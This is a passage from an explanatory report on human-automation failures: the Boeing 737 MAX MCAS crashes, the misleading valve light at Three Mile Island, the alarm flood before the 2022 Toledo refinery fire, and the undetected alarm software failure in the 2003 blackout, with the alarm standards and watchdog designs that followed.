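Pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer's movement with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabilizer again, by a fixed amount from its current position. If each correction fell short of MCAS's nose-down movement by the same small amount, the aircraft would be out of balance by 20 times that amount after 20 rounds. Once the imbalance was large enough, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the column.

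Boeing did not tell airline pilots that MCAS existed. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a critical report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a plan to downplay the system. Boeing also rejected an indicator light for MCAS, and references to the system disappeared from pilots' material. Much of the motive was commercial. Boeing had designed and marketed the MAX as an aircraft existing 737 pilots could fly after "Level B" training, which needs no simulator, and a prominent new flight control system could have put that training level at risk.

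Boeing also had an engineering argument that pilots did not need to know about MCAS. It reasoned that if the stabilizer moved when it should not, pilots would see the effect and use the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, whatever the cause. This argument depends on the effect looking like the one in the procedure. Boeing expected pilots to recognize a continuous nose-down movement, but MCAS ran for about ten seconds, stopped when the pilots countered it, and started again.

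### The AOA DISAGREE alert

The 737 MAX was supposed to alert pilots to a faulty vane by showing "AOA DISAGREE" on their displays when the two angle-of-attack readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing had introduced the alert on the 737 NG at a customer's request, made it standard in 2006, and carried it over to the MAX.

Airlines could also buy an angle-of-attack indicator, a dial that shows the reading itself. Boeing's supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, wrote the display software so that the alert worked only on aircraft with this dial. The alert therefore could not appear on more than 80 percent of the MAX aircraft delivered before the first crash. Boeing has publicly blamed the supplier, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing tested the software in July 2015 and missed the fault.

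Boeing discovered the fault in the alert in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service, and sent a problem report only to the supplier. Boeing engineers and pilots reviewed the fault and decided in September to leave the repair until 2020, when the company planned to update the software for a larger variant, the MAX 10. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorized to act on its behalf agreed to the delay. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. In August 2018 it produced a flight manual for Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, that described and pictured the alert as working, although it did not work on Lion Air's aircraft.

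The FAA and the airlines learned of the fault only after a Lion Air MAX crashed that October. Boeing said its senior leadership had not known before then either. It published a statement on the alert on May 5, 2019, after the second crash.

### Lion Air flight 610

The Lion Air aircraft had a refurbished left vane that a repair shop had calibrated wrongly. Mechanics installed it in Denpasar, Bali, and Indonesian investigators could not establish whether the mechanics had tested it properly. In flight it read about 20 degrees higher than the right vane, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report on both MAX crashes.

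A different crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta on the flight before the accident. The captain's stick shaker started at takeoff and continued for the whole flight. MCAS pushed the nose down several times before the crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor. He switched the motor back on, but the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected it again. The crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain told an engineer about alerts for disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes and a warning light for the system that gives the controls their feel.

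On October 29, 2018, flight 610 left Jakarta with the vane still in place and 189 people on board. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted off the runway. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings were lower than the first officer's. To check the readings against a source outside the aircraft, the first officer asked an air traffic controller to confirm the aircraft's altitude and later its speed.

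When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS became active and pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew countered it, but five seconds later it acted again, and they countered it again. They then extended the flaps, which disabled MCAS for almost two minutes, but the recorded data do not show whether they knew why the movements had stopped. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew reversed each movement until the last few, which they only partly corrected. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing everyone on board.

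During those minutes the cockpit signals called for different things.

| Signal | Usual response |
|---|---|
| Stick shaker | Lower the nose and add thrust |
| Airspeeds disagree | Airspeed Unreliable checklist |
| Altitudes disagree | Altitude Disagree checklist |
| Repeated nose-down movement | Runaway Stabilizer checklist, which cuts off the electric motor |

One faulty vane caused all four, and only the last response would have stopped MCAS. The first response would have made things worse, because the aircraft was not close to a stall and MCAS was already pushing the nose down. The crew of the previous flight worked through all three checklists before landing.

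### How Boeing expected pilots to respond

Before certification, manufacturers list what could go wrong with each system and rate how serious it would be. The rating determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The rating assumed that pilots would readily recognize the stabilizer movement, correct it immediately and, if it continued, follow the runaway stabilizer procedure. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions.

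Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but it reproduced only part of the failure. Its engineers made the stabilizer move as MCAS would, but they did not simulate a faulty vane, so the stick shaker did not activate and no airspeed or altitude alerts appeared. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses. On the two accident flights and the Lion Air flight before them, the crews responded in three different ways, and none matched Boeing's assumptions.

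One of those crews did bring the aircraft under control without having heard of MCAS, but it activated several times before they found the right switches. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond at once. The NTSB also cited a 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry, which noted that there was no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make an error with a given design.

The second crash suggests that information alone would not have been enough. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots an expanded runaway stabilizer procedure that described the effects of a bad vane. Shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off on March 10, 2019, its left vane suddenly read 59 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS acted twice. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was already out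 of balance and they had to keep pulling to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, the cutout switches were apparently back on, according to the flight data. The captain's trim switches moved the stabilizer briefly in the right direction, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

### Would the alert have helped?

Boeing has maintained that it was right to postpone repairing the AOA DISAGREE alert because the aircraft was no less safe without it. The FAA agreed that safety regulations did not require the alert. There is a reasonable case for Boeing's view. Pilots fly by speed, altitude and the position of the nose, and rarely need the angle of attack. On flight 610, the alert would have been one more message among many. Its text would not have included MCAS, and the crew could not have made the connection themselves because Boeing had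 not told them that MCAS existed.

The case is much weaker for the previous flight, because an alert that is of little use to a crew in an emergency can still help the mechanics who work on the aircraft afterward. The alert would have pointed to the vanes, unlike any of the signals that the captain reported to the engineer. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counted its absence as one of three missed chances to find the faulty part before flight 610 left, along with the checks at the repair shop and at installation.

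Lion Air's manual made the alert's failure to appear worse than having no alert, because a pilot or mechanic who trusted the manual would have taken it as a sign that the vanes agreed. The alert had also become more important since Boeing introduced it, because a faulty vane on the MAX could cause MCAS to move the stabilizer. The FAA told the committee that even if the alert was unnecessary, it had to work on every MAX Boeing built once it was part of the approved design.

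### The repairs and the rules

The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, and cleared it to fly again on November 18, 2020. Boeing had made four main changes to the software:

- MCAS compares the two vanes and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises, and pilots no longer reset it by using their switches.
- It stops before the stabilizer has moved so far that the pilots cannot control the nose with the column alone.
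- The AOA DISAGREE alert works on every aircraft, with or without the dial.

The comparison is an interlock. With only two vanes, the software cannot identify which one is wrong, but it does not have to, because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. If both vanes were wrong by a similar amount, the comparison would not detect the error, much as the Royal Majesty's autopilot did not detect an error that both its position estimates shared. The limits on movement would still protect the aircraft in that case.

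Boeing also added or revised eight emergency procedures, and the FAA required special training for MAX pilots. But the FAA's review no longer allowed safe flight to depend on how fast the crew carried out a procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system. The FAA also applied this requirement to a rare computer fault, for which Boeing added a monitor that detects and shuts off false stabilizer commands.

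Crew alerting as a whole has changed more slowly. US rules already required alerts to be easy to notice and understand, even when several appear together. The NTSB asked the FAA to also require tools that show pilots which action to take first. Congress took up the idea in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Starting in December 2022, the act barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner without an alerting system that separates warnings from less urgent messages and helps the crew set priorities.

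The 737's older cockpit has no such system, and the FAA had not certified the MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest versions of the MAX, by the deadline. Congress exempted them in December 2022 but in return required the whole MAX fleet to have a further source of angle-of-attack data, which a computer calculates from other measurements, and a way for pilots to shut off a false stall or overspeed warning. Aircraft already in service must have both within three years of the MAX 10's certification.

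## Three Mile Island and the Toledo refinery: a misleading light and too many alarms

In 1979, a light misled operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The light worked as designed, unlike the sensors that gave false readings in the 737 accidents. It showed only that the control system had sent a valve the signal to close. The valve had stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours while the operators believed it was shut.

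The operators also faced about 100 alarms within minutes, which did little to help them find the leak. In 2022, a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, recorded more than 3,700 alarms in the 12 hours before a fire that killed two workers.

### The valve that stuck open

In a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island, water carries heat away from the nuclear fuel, and high pressure keeps the water from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, helps control the pressure. If the pressure climbs too high, a relief valve on top of the tank opens.

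At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor's cooling water heated up, the pressure rose, and the relief valve opened. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut itself down, but radioactive material in the fuel kept giving off heat. The pressure then fell, and 13 seconds into the accident the relief valve should have closed.

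The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the valve's light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. That inference is safe as long as the valve responds to the signal, but the light was misleading when the valve stuck, which was when the operators most needed it.

The water level in the pressurizer also misled the operators, who used it to judge how much water the reactor held. As the pressure dropped, some of the water in the reactor turned to steam, which pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the reactor was losing water.

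Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and added about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators had learned in training not to let the system fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control. About two and a half minutes later, operator Edward Frederick shut down one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The automation had responded correctly to the leak, but the operators overrode it because they thought there was too much water in the system.

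### Two hours of other evidence

Several other instruments and alarms pointed to a leak.

| Time (a.m.) | Evidence | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| First two hours | The drain pipe from the relief valve was hot, reaching 285°F | Put it down to an old leak and leftover heat |
| 4:11 | An alarm signaled high water in the sump of the reactor building | Stopped the sump pumps at about 4:39 |
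| About 4:20 | Temperature and pressure were rising in the reactor building | Turned on cooling equipment and fans |
| Soon after 5:00 | The main coolant pumps shook because they were pumping steam as well as water | Shut them down to protect them |

The drain pipe's temperature was the most direct evidence, since the escaping water and steam ran through the pipe. Under one emergency procedure, 200°F indicated an open relief valve. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered readings of just over 200°F before the accident. He recalled readings of about 230°F during the accident and thought the pipe was still hot from the relief valve's first opening. That explanation was reasonable for the first few minutes, but much less so after an hour or two.

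The operators stopped the leak at 6:22 a.m. by closing a backup valve, 2 hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve opened. Witnesses disagreed about whose idea it was. Leland Rogers, who worked for the reactor's manufacturer, remembered asking about the backup valve in a telephone call. Frederick credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but also testified that the crew closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to do. In the first two accounts, the idea came from someone who had not spent the night believing that the relief valve was shut.

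In the first 100 minutes, the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons of water, more than a third of its coolant. The operators did not start replacing it at full flow until almost an hour after they closed the valve. As much as two-thirds of the core may have been above the water by 6:48, and later calculations put the temperature in parts of the core as high as 3,500 to 4,000°F.

Other investigations blamed operator error, pointing out that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. The President's Commission accepted that point but said it did not reach the fundamental causes. It also found the operators' training deficient. The operators would have had reason to doubt the pressurizer level if they had known the valve was open, and training to recognize this kind of leak would have given them reason to doubt the light.

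### Showing the measured state

The accident suggests a design rule that an indicator should show the measured state of a device. For a valve, this requires a sensor that detects either its position or the flow in the pipe beyond it. A control system that has both the command and the measurement can also compare them. If it has sent a command to close a valve and the sensor still reads "open" after the few seconds the valve needs to move, it can sound an alarm.

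An accurate indicator helps only if operators see it. At Three Mile Island, two lights indicated that valves on the emergency water lines to the steam generators were closed when they should have been open. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. They took eight minutes to notice that the valves were closed. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome, but it added to the confusion.

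The alarms added to the problem. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room. When that many alarms are normally lit, a new one is hard to pick out. Craig Faust, one of the operators, said afterward that he "would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel".

But the number of alarms does not fully explain why the operators missed the leak. Frederick took a telephone call about the water in the sump and confirmed it on the control room computer. He recommended stopping the sump pumps because he did not know where the water had come from and did not want to pump it out of the building. He had the information from the alarm but believed the most likely source of the water was shut.

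### The Toledo refinery

The fire at the BP-Husky refinery on September 20, 2022, killed two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, and caused about $597 million in damage. The investigation report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), traces the fire to a small upset the evening before.

The refinery's crude tower separated crude oil into products, including naphtha, a flammable liquid that collected in a drum along with some water. A new gauge for the water had been in service for about six weeks. With the old gauge, water spilled over into the naphtha line at a reading of 100 percent, but with the new one it did so at 69 percent. Nobody had told the operators about the change. On the evening of September 19, the reading rose to 69 percent and stayed there, which looked like a steady level even though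 the water was overflowing.

The water raised the pressure in equipment downstream, and by morning a relief valve was opening and closing so violently that a small pipe broke off. Operators shut down the unit that normally treated the naphtha and routed gas around the gas plant. Naphtha could then go only to storage, through a valve too small to handle the flow during an upset.

The crude tower was unstable for the rest of the day, and its high-pressure alarm was active for about eight hours. In mid-afternoon, managers discussed shutting the tower down or running it without fresh oil, and decided against both. One of them wrote an email summarizing the meeting but never sent it, and the CSB found no evidence that the night shift learned what the managers had decided.

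### The alarms that mattered

Soon after the night shift took over, an operator cut the supply of light crude oil to reduce the amount of naphtha. The sudden change upset the tower again, and the naphtha drum began to fill. To make room, the operators opened a valve to the gas plant, where they planned to store the naphtha. They did not know that the day shift had closed the outlet at the bottom of the gas plant's tower. The naphtha filled this tower and spilled through a bypass pipe into the fuel gas drum, which normally held gas for the refinery's furnaces and boilers.

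| Time (p.m.) | Signal | Response in the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 5:39 | High level in the naphtha drum | Opened the valve to the gas plant at 5:41 |
| 5:53 | High level in the gas plant's tower, from two instruments | Temporarily hid both alarms at 6:06 |
| 6:10 | High level in the fuel gas drum | Radioed outside workers at 6:16 to check it |
| 6:15 | Very high level in the fuel gas drum | Acknowledged the alarm at 6:21 and told workers to drain the drum fast |
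| 6:30 | High flow from the gas plant to the fuel gas drum, 22 alarms in one minute | None that investigators could find |
| 6:39 | Explosive level of gas beside the drum | No alarm in the control room |

The two alarms from the gas plant's tower gave the earliest warning of the overflow. The operators had deliberately sent naphtha to the gas plant, so they probably saw a high level there as expected. Three minutes after an operator hid the alarms, naphtha reached the fuel gas drum.

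The flow alarm was the best clue to where the liquid was coming from, but it was also the most frequent alarm in the hour before the fire, and the repetition may have made it easier to dismiss. Closing the valve to the gas plant would have stopped the flow, but nobody closed it until 7:04, 18 minutes after the fire started.

The control room operators responded to the fuel gas drum's alarm as they usually did, by asking workers outside to drain the drum. The refinery had no written procedure for a high liquid level in it. This time, naphtha was pouring in at more than 18,700 barrels a day, while the drain to the closed flare system could remove about 9,800. The Morrissey brothers also drained the drum to a sewer, then removed a cover from a valve on the side of the drum and released liquid onto the ground. They may have thought it was mostly water, as others on the shift did. The vapor caught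 fire at 6:46.

A gas detector near the drum had reached its alarm level seven minutes earlier. A configuration error had disabled its alarm in the control room, where the console still displayed the reading as a number. Without an alarm, the overloaded operators had no particular reason to look at it. The detector's horn was sounding outside and could be heard in the background of a radio call.

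### A gauge that measured the wrong liquid

The fuel gas drum had two level gauges, and their readings showed what was in it. One used radar to find the surface of the liquid. The other measured the pressure of the liquid and calculated the height from it. Pressure depends on density as well as height:

*indicated level = true level × (density of the liquid ÷ density used for calibration)*

Technicians had calibrated the pressure gauge for a watery solution with a density of 0.998 relative to water, but the naphtha's relative density was about 0.67. When the liquid reached the top of the measured range, the gauge therefore read about 67 percent, too low to set off its alarm for a very high level. When workers opened a small valve at the gauge to drain more liquid, the reading fell to zero, falsely suggesting that the drum was emptying.

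Unlike the light at Three Mile Island, this gauge did measure the state of the equipment, but it measured pressure, and the level it displayed was correct only for one liquid. The radar gauge read 100 percent, and the difference between the two readings was a sign that the drum contained naphtha. The same mismatch had appeared in November 2019, when naphtha overflowed into the drum by the same route. That time, the operators closed the valve before any reached the furnaces. BP's investigation led to repairs on other equipment but did not address the overflow. Since the fire, the refinery's new owner has added an alarm that sounds when the gauges differ by more than 10 percent.

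An interlock could have prevented the overflow without anyone having to interpret a gauge. Engineers designing the gas plant had planned one that would close the naphtha valve automatically when the tower's level was high, but a review team deleted it in 2016.

### How plants manage alarms

Refineries and chemical plants follow three closely related documents on alarms. The oldest is the guide EEMUA 191, first published in 1999. EEMUA, an association of companies that own and operate industrial plants, developed it with input from the British safety regulator. The International Society of Automation (ISA) published the US standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009 and updated it in 2016. ISA-18.2 became the basis of the third document, the international standard IEC 62682.

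Under all three standards, an alarm must require a timely response. Sands, co-chair of the ISA committee, describes this in Control Global's *A step-by-step approach to managing alarms* as a defined action to be taken "in minutes, not days". A plant that follows the standards reviews its alarms one by one and removes any that fail this test. Many of the 52 or more alarms that stayed lit at Three Mile Island would probably have failed it.

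Each remaining alarm gets a priority, which the control system shows by color or sound. At Toledo, the first alarm from the fuel gas drum was marked as high priority, but it was one of 55 alarms between 6:10 and 6:17, and the operators took six minutes to act on it.

Engineers can also reduce the number of alarms from a single problem. If a tank's alarm sounds at 80 percent and the level wobbles between 79 and 81 percent, the alarm will sound repeatedly. With a "deadband" of 5 points, it resets only after the level falls below 75 percent, so it sounds once. A time delay has a similar effect, because the alarm sounds only if the level stays high for a set number of seconds.

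Suppression hides alarms that are not useful in the current situation. A control system can do this automatically, for example by hiding low-flow alarms on a pump that is shut down. Operators can also hide an alarm for a limited time, which is called "shelving", as Toledo's operators did with the two tower alarms. The standards allow plants to forbid shelving for important alarms. The table of contents of the IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) lists rules for displaying and recording shelved alarms and for reviewing alarms when shifts change.

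### How far Toledo exceeded the limits

An alarm flood usually means more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes. The ASM Consortium, an industry group, considers 10 the most that one person can analyze and act on in that time. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) counts a flood as over only when the rate drops below five in 10 minutes. By that rule, the only break in Toledo's flood between 7:00 a.m. and the fire came at 4:20 p.m., while the night shift was arriving.

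Between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m. the console recorded 3,712 alarms, an average of about 52 every ten minutes, or one every 12 seconds. The table compares this rate with typical limits published by Emerson, a maker of control systems.

| Measure | Target | Action limit | Toledo, September 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | 1–2 | Above 3 | 52 (the 12 hours) |
| Most alarms in 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | Above 10 | 281 (night shift) |
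| Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Under 1% | Above 5% | 69% (the whole day) |

Toledo's average was about five times the flood threshold and at least 26 times the target. Both limits are for one operator, but even if two people had split the alarms evenly, each would have had about 26 every 10 minutes.

The CSB concluded that deadbands and delays would have made the alarm flood more manageable, allowing the operators to stop the naphtha. Judging by its own figures, these measures would probably not have been enough to end the flood. From 5:30 to 6:45 p.m. the console received 765 alarms, or 102 every 10 minutes. Much of this was repetition, since six alarms accounted for nearly half of the total. But 203 different alarms sounded, and if each had sounded only once, the operators would still have received 27 every 10 minutes.

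According to EEMUA's guidance, more than 100 alarms in the 10 minutes after an upset will very likely lead operators to abandon the alarm system, and 20 to 100 is "hard to cope with". Removing every repeated alarm would have brought Toledo into the 20 to 100 range. To reduce the number further, the refinery would have had to suppress alarms that merely followed from others, or shut down the tower so that fewer things were going wrong. Most of the important alarms that evening were true, so this problem differs from the one in hospitals, where false alarms wear down trust. Staff who answer requests from a fleet of robotaxis would face the same limit on attention if many cars requested help at once.

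### Do plants meet the limits?

The evidence is thin, but Toledo's monthly records from 2022 are among the more useful. From January to March, the console averaged between 5 and 8 alarms an hour, well within the usual target of 12. It was in alarm flood for 0.2 to 1.3 percent of the time, close to the 1 percent limit. Both figures stayed low while much of the plant was shut for maintenance. When it restarted in July, they rose to 31 alarms an hour and 13 percent of the time in flood. This plant, at least, could meet the limits in normal running, but its operators needed the alarms less then than at other times.

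In a student dissertation, Hills compared alarm data from two companies with the three documents and found that very frequent alarms distorted the performance figures. Two companies are too few to show how plants in general perform.

Monthly averages also hide floods. ISA-18.2 recommends that a system be in flood for less than about 1 percent of the time, measured over at least 30 days. One percent of a 30-day month is 7.2 hours, so an operator could spend most of a shift in a flood without the plant missing the target. Even the day of the fire would not have stood out much in a monthly average. September 19 was a fairly normal day, with 9.5 alarms an hour and 0.7 percent of the time in flood. If every day except the day of the fire had been like September 19, the month would have averaged about 17.6 alarms an hour and 3 percent of the time in flood. Both figures miss the targets, but neither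 reaches the action limits in Emerson's table, which are 18 alarms an hour and 5 percent.

The CSB therefore asked the refinery's new owner to judge alarm performance during individual upsets as well as monthly. The owner adopted EEMUA's limits for upsets and now analyzes floods daily, according to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* of December 2024. The owner also reviewed its alarms, and the CSB accepted that the console's performance had improved significantly but gave no figures. The CSB also asked ISA to add targets to its standard for how long a single flood lasts and how many alarms it contains. ISA agreed and supplied a timetable, but the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) still listed the request as open that May.

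## The 2003 blackout and other alarm systems that failed silently

The operators at the Toledo refinery had more alarms than they could read, but on August 14, 2003, operators in another Ohio control room received none for about 90 minutes because their alarm software had stopped working. They assumed that their power grid was healthy. Three major transmission lines failed before anyone in the room reported a problem with the computers, and soon after 16:05 the failures spread beyond northeastern Ohio.

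The blackout hit an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). Some parts of the United States had no power for two days.

### A control room without alarms

The utility FirstEnergy ran its part of the grid with an energy management system, a group of computers that collected readings from power plants and substations, displayed them, and let operators work switches remotely. An alarm program checked the incoming data and alerted operators when equipment changed state, for example when a circuit breaker opened, or when a reading such as voltage passed a limit.

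FirstEnergy's operators received their last valid alarm at 14:14, according to *August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. The alarm program then stalled, but most of the system kept collecting accurate data and sending it to neighboring grid operators. FirstEnergy's operators could still have found a failed line by paging through their screens, but they had no reason to, because they normally relied on alarms to know where to look.

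| Time | Computers | Power lines |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Last valid alarm | |
| 14:20–14:25 | Some terminals in substations fail | |
| 14:27 | | Star–South Canton line disconnects and reconnects |
| 14:41 | Main alarm server fails, backup takes over | |
| 14:54 | Backup server fails | |
| 15:05 | | Harding–Chamberlin line disconnects |
| 15:08 | Technicians restart the main server, but alarms stay off | |
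| 15:32 | | Hanna–Juniper line disconnects |
| 15:41 | | Star–South Canton line disconnects and stays off |
| 15:42 | An operator reports that nothing is updating | |
| 16:05 | | Sammis–Star line disconnects and the cascade begins |

The first three lines failed because they touched trees, which FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. When a line touches a tree, current flows to the ground and protective equipment disconnects the line. The Harding–Chamberlin line was carrying only 44 percent of its rated load when it failed. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, until the overloaded Sammis–Star line disconnected too. Lines and power plants in neighboring areas then shut off automatically to avoid damage.

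### The fault and the backup that inherited it

FirstEnergy's system was GE's XA/21. Engineers took about eight weeks to find the fault in it, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug*. They reproduced the failure only after slowing the software down in a laboratory and feeding it alarms.

The fault was a race condition, an error that depends on the exact timing of two processes. Two parts of the software needed to write to the same block of data. One should have waited for the other to finish, but a coding error let both write at once if they tried to do so within milliseconds of each other. This corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an infinite loop.

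GE's Mike Unum told The Register that the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering the bug, and he doubted that more testing would have found it. The computer scientist Peter Neumann blamed a lack of discipline in how companies design and run critical software. Both may be right, but FirstEnergy could have protected itself without finding the bug, just by detecting that the alarm program had stopped producing alarms.

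While the alarm program looped, unprocessed data piled up, and the overload probably helped bring down the main server at 14:41. The program moved automatically to FirstEnergy's standby server, but it was still stalled, and the standby failed 13 minutes later. The standby could take over if the main server's hardware failed, but this fault was in the software and moved with it.

Each server failure automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer technicians. They restarted the main server, and at 15:08 its diagnostics showed that all the expected programs were running. The alarm program was among them, but it was stuck in an infinite loop and still produced no alarms. The technicians did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again.

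FirstEnergy said the technicians were unaware of the alarm failure until an operator told them at 15:42, but the task force thought they would have known that losing both servers meant losing the alarms. Both could be true if the technicians thought the restart had fixed everything. After 15:42 they and the operators discussed a full "cold" restart, which would have cleared the fault. They decided against it because the grid was already precarious and the operators would have had even less information during the restart.

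### Why the quiet seemed normal

To the operators, this failure looked like a quiet afternoon, but such a long silence was evidence of a fault. On a typical day, scores of routine alarms would have printed in the 90 minutes after 14:14, according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a report by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid.

A rough calculation shows that the lack of alarms was strong evidence of a failure. If 60 alarms normally arrive at random over 90 minutes, the average rate *r* is two every three minutes, and the probability of no alarm for *t* minutes is *e*^(−*rt*). For 15 minutes this is *e*^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. Real alarms come in bursts, so long gaps are more common than this, but a gap of 90 minutes should still have been very rare.

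People are poor at noticing that something has not happened, as Dekker argued about the pilots of Turkish Airlines flight 1951. There were also more visible clues. Screens that usually refreshed in one to three seconds sometimes took up to 59 seconds. Pens on paper charts drew flat lines because they were repeating the last valid reading. One operator recorded the loss of alarms in his log beside the time 14:14, but investigators could not tell whether he wrote this at the time or later.

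Nobody put these clues together. The operators kept separate handwritten logs, and the one responsible for voltage worked across the hall from the one responsible for transmission lines. The control room also lacked a map board, a wall display of the whole grid that many other control rooms had. A map board might have shown at a glance which lines were out of service.

### The calls from outside

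American Electric Power (AEP), a neighboring utility, controlled the other end of the Star–South Canton line. At 14:32 it called FirstEnergy to ask about the line's brief disconnection five minutes earlier, but FirstEnergy's operator had seen nothing. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from equipment at its substation, and the operator replied that he had no alarms and so saw no problem. A minute later, AEP's staff decided to treat their own evidence as a "fluke". FirstEnergy's silent alarms had misled them even though AEP's own instruments were working.

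The operator's doubt was reasonable at first. The line had reconnected within moments, so the display would have shown it in service, and the alarm log that should have recorded the interruption was blank. By the second call, though, another line, Harding–Chamberlin, had been out for nearly 14 minutes, and checking more of the displays would have revealed the outage.

From 15:35, power plants called about voltage spikes and swings. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant said he knew "something ain't right". FirstEnergy's staff now believed there was a problem but thought it was on somebody else's system. At 15:45 a tree-trimming crew reported seeing a line hit a tree but named the wrong line, and the operator could see that the line they named was still carrying power. As late as 15:56, someone in FirstEnergy's control room suggested that AEP must have lost major equipment.

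The Midwest ISO (MISO), which coordinated reliability across the region, should have been able to correct this picture. But one of its main tools, a program that calculates the state of the whole grid, had also failed silently. The program normally ran every five minutes. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *How and Why the Blackout Began*, an analyst had turned off this schedule to fix an error, forgotten to turn it back on, and gone to lunch. Staff noticed at about 14:40, but missing information about another line kept the program from working properly for most of the next hour. It was fully back in service at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

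### Would a warning have prevented the blackout?

The final report found that FirstEnergy had no procedures to keep operators "continually aware of the functional state of their critical monitoring tools". NERC listed the lack of any system for detecting an alarm failure among the causes of the blackout. The automatic pages reported only failed terminals and servers, and nothing monitored the alarm program itself.

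If the technicians had told the operators about the server failures at 14:54, the operators would have had 11 minutes' notice before losing the first major line. An automatic warning shortly after 14:14 would have given them about 50 minutes. NERC concluded that operators who knew about the alarm failure could have found the Harding–Chamberlin outage soon after 15:05 and would have taken the outside calls more seriously.

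They would then have had to act on it, most reliably by deliberately cutting off some customers to reduce the load on the lines. The task force's modeling indicates that cutting 500 to 1,000 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service. By 15:46 the operators would have needed to cut at least 1,500 to 2,500 megawatts, and it may already have been too late.

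It is uncertain whether they would have done so. FirstEnergy had not trained its operators for emergencies on a simulator, and it never declared an emergency, even after its control room operators understood that the system was in trouble. AEP, whose alarms were working, saw an overload coming at 15:35 but requested a change in power transfers that would have had little effect. A warning would have given FirstEnergy a much better chance of preventing the blackout, but its operators also needed practice in making an unpopular decision quickly.

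### Heartbeats and watchdogs

Bainbridge asked in 1983 who notices when the alarm system is not working properly. Engineers commonly use a second, simpler device, called a watchdog timer, to detect such a failure. The alarm program sends the timer a signal, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, and each heartbeat restarts it. If the timer reaches its limit, it raises its own alarm.

For example, if the program sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and the watchdog waits 30 seconds, operators learn of a failure within 30 seconds of the last heartbeat. A shorter wait would cause more false alarms when the program is busy. A lack of heartbeats is always abnormal, so operators don't have to judge whether they have received unusually few alarms.

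The heartbeat has to depend on the alarm program working. If a separate routine on the same server sends the heartbeat, it can continue while the alarm program is stuck in a loop, much as FirstEnergy's diagnostics showed every program running at 15:08. A stricter design sends a heartbeat only after the alarm program finishes processing an event. An even stricter design tests the whole chain by having a computer feed in an artificial fault every minute or so and check that the alarm reaches the operator's console.

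NERC's North American reliability standard *TOP-010-1* now requires an "alarm process monitor" that notifies system operators when their alarm processor fails. In 2003, FirstEnergy's automatic pages went only to technicians. The standard applies to the organizations that operate transmission lines and those that balance supply with demand. NERC places the same duty on regional coordinators such as MISO.

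NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives heartbeat and watchdog monitors as examples of ways to detect a failed alarm processor. The monitor can be part of the same computer system, but it must not fail when the alarm processor does. FirstEnergy's standby server would not have met that condition. The standard also requires procedures for judging the quality of live data and indicating that quality to operators. These procedures may cover data that have not updated within a set time, which would include the flat lines on FirstEnergy's charts.

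The requirement for an alarm monitor sets no time limit for the notice. It also lets a company offer system specifications as evidence that it complies, although only a test can show that the monitor engineers planned actually works. A watchdog can also fail silently, so someone has to deliberately stop the heartbeat from time to time and check that the alarm sounds.

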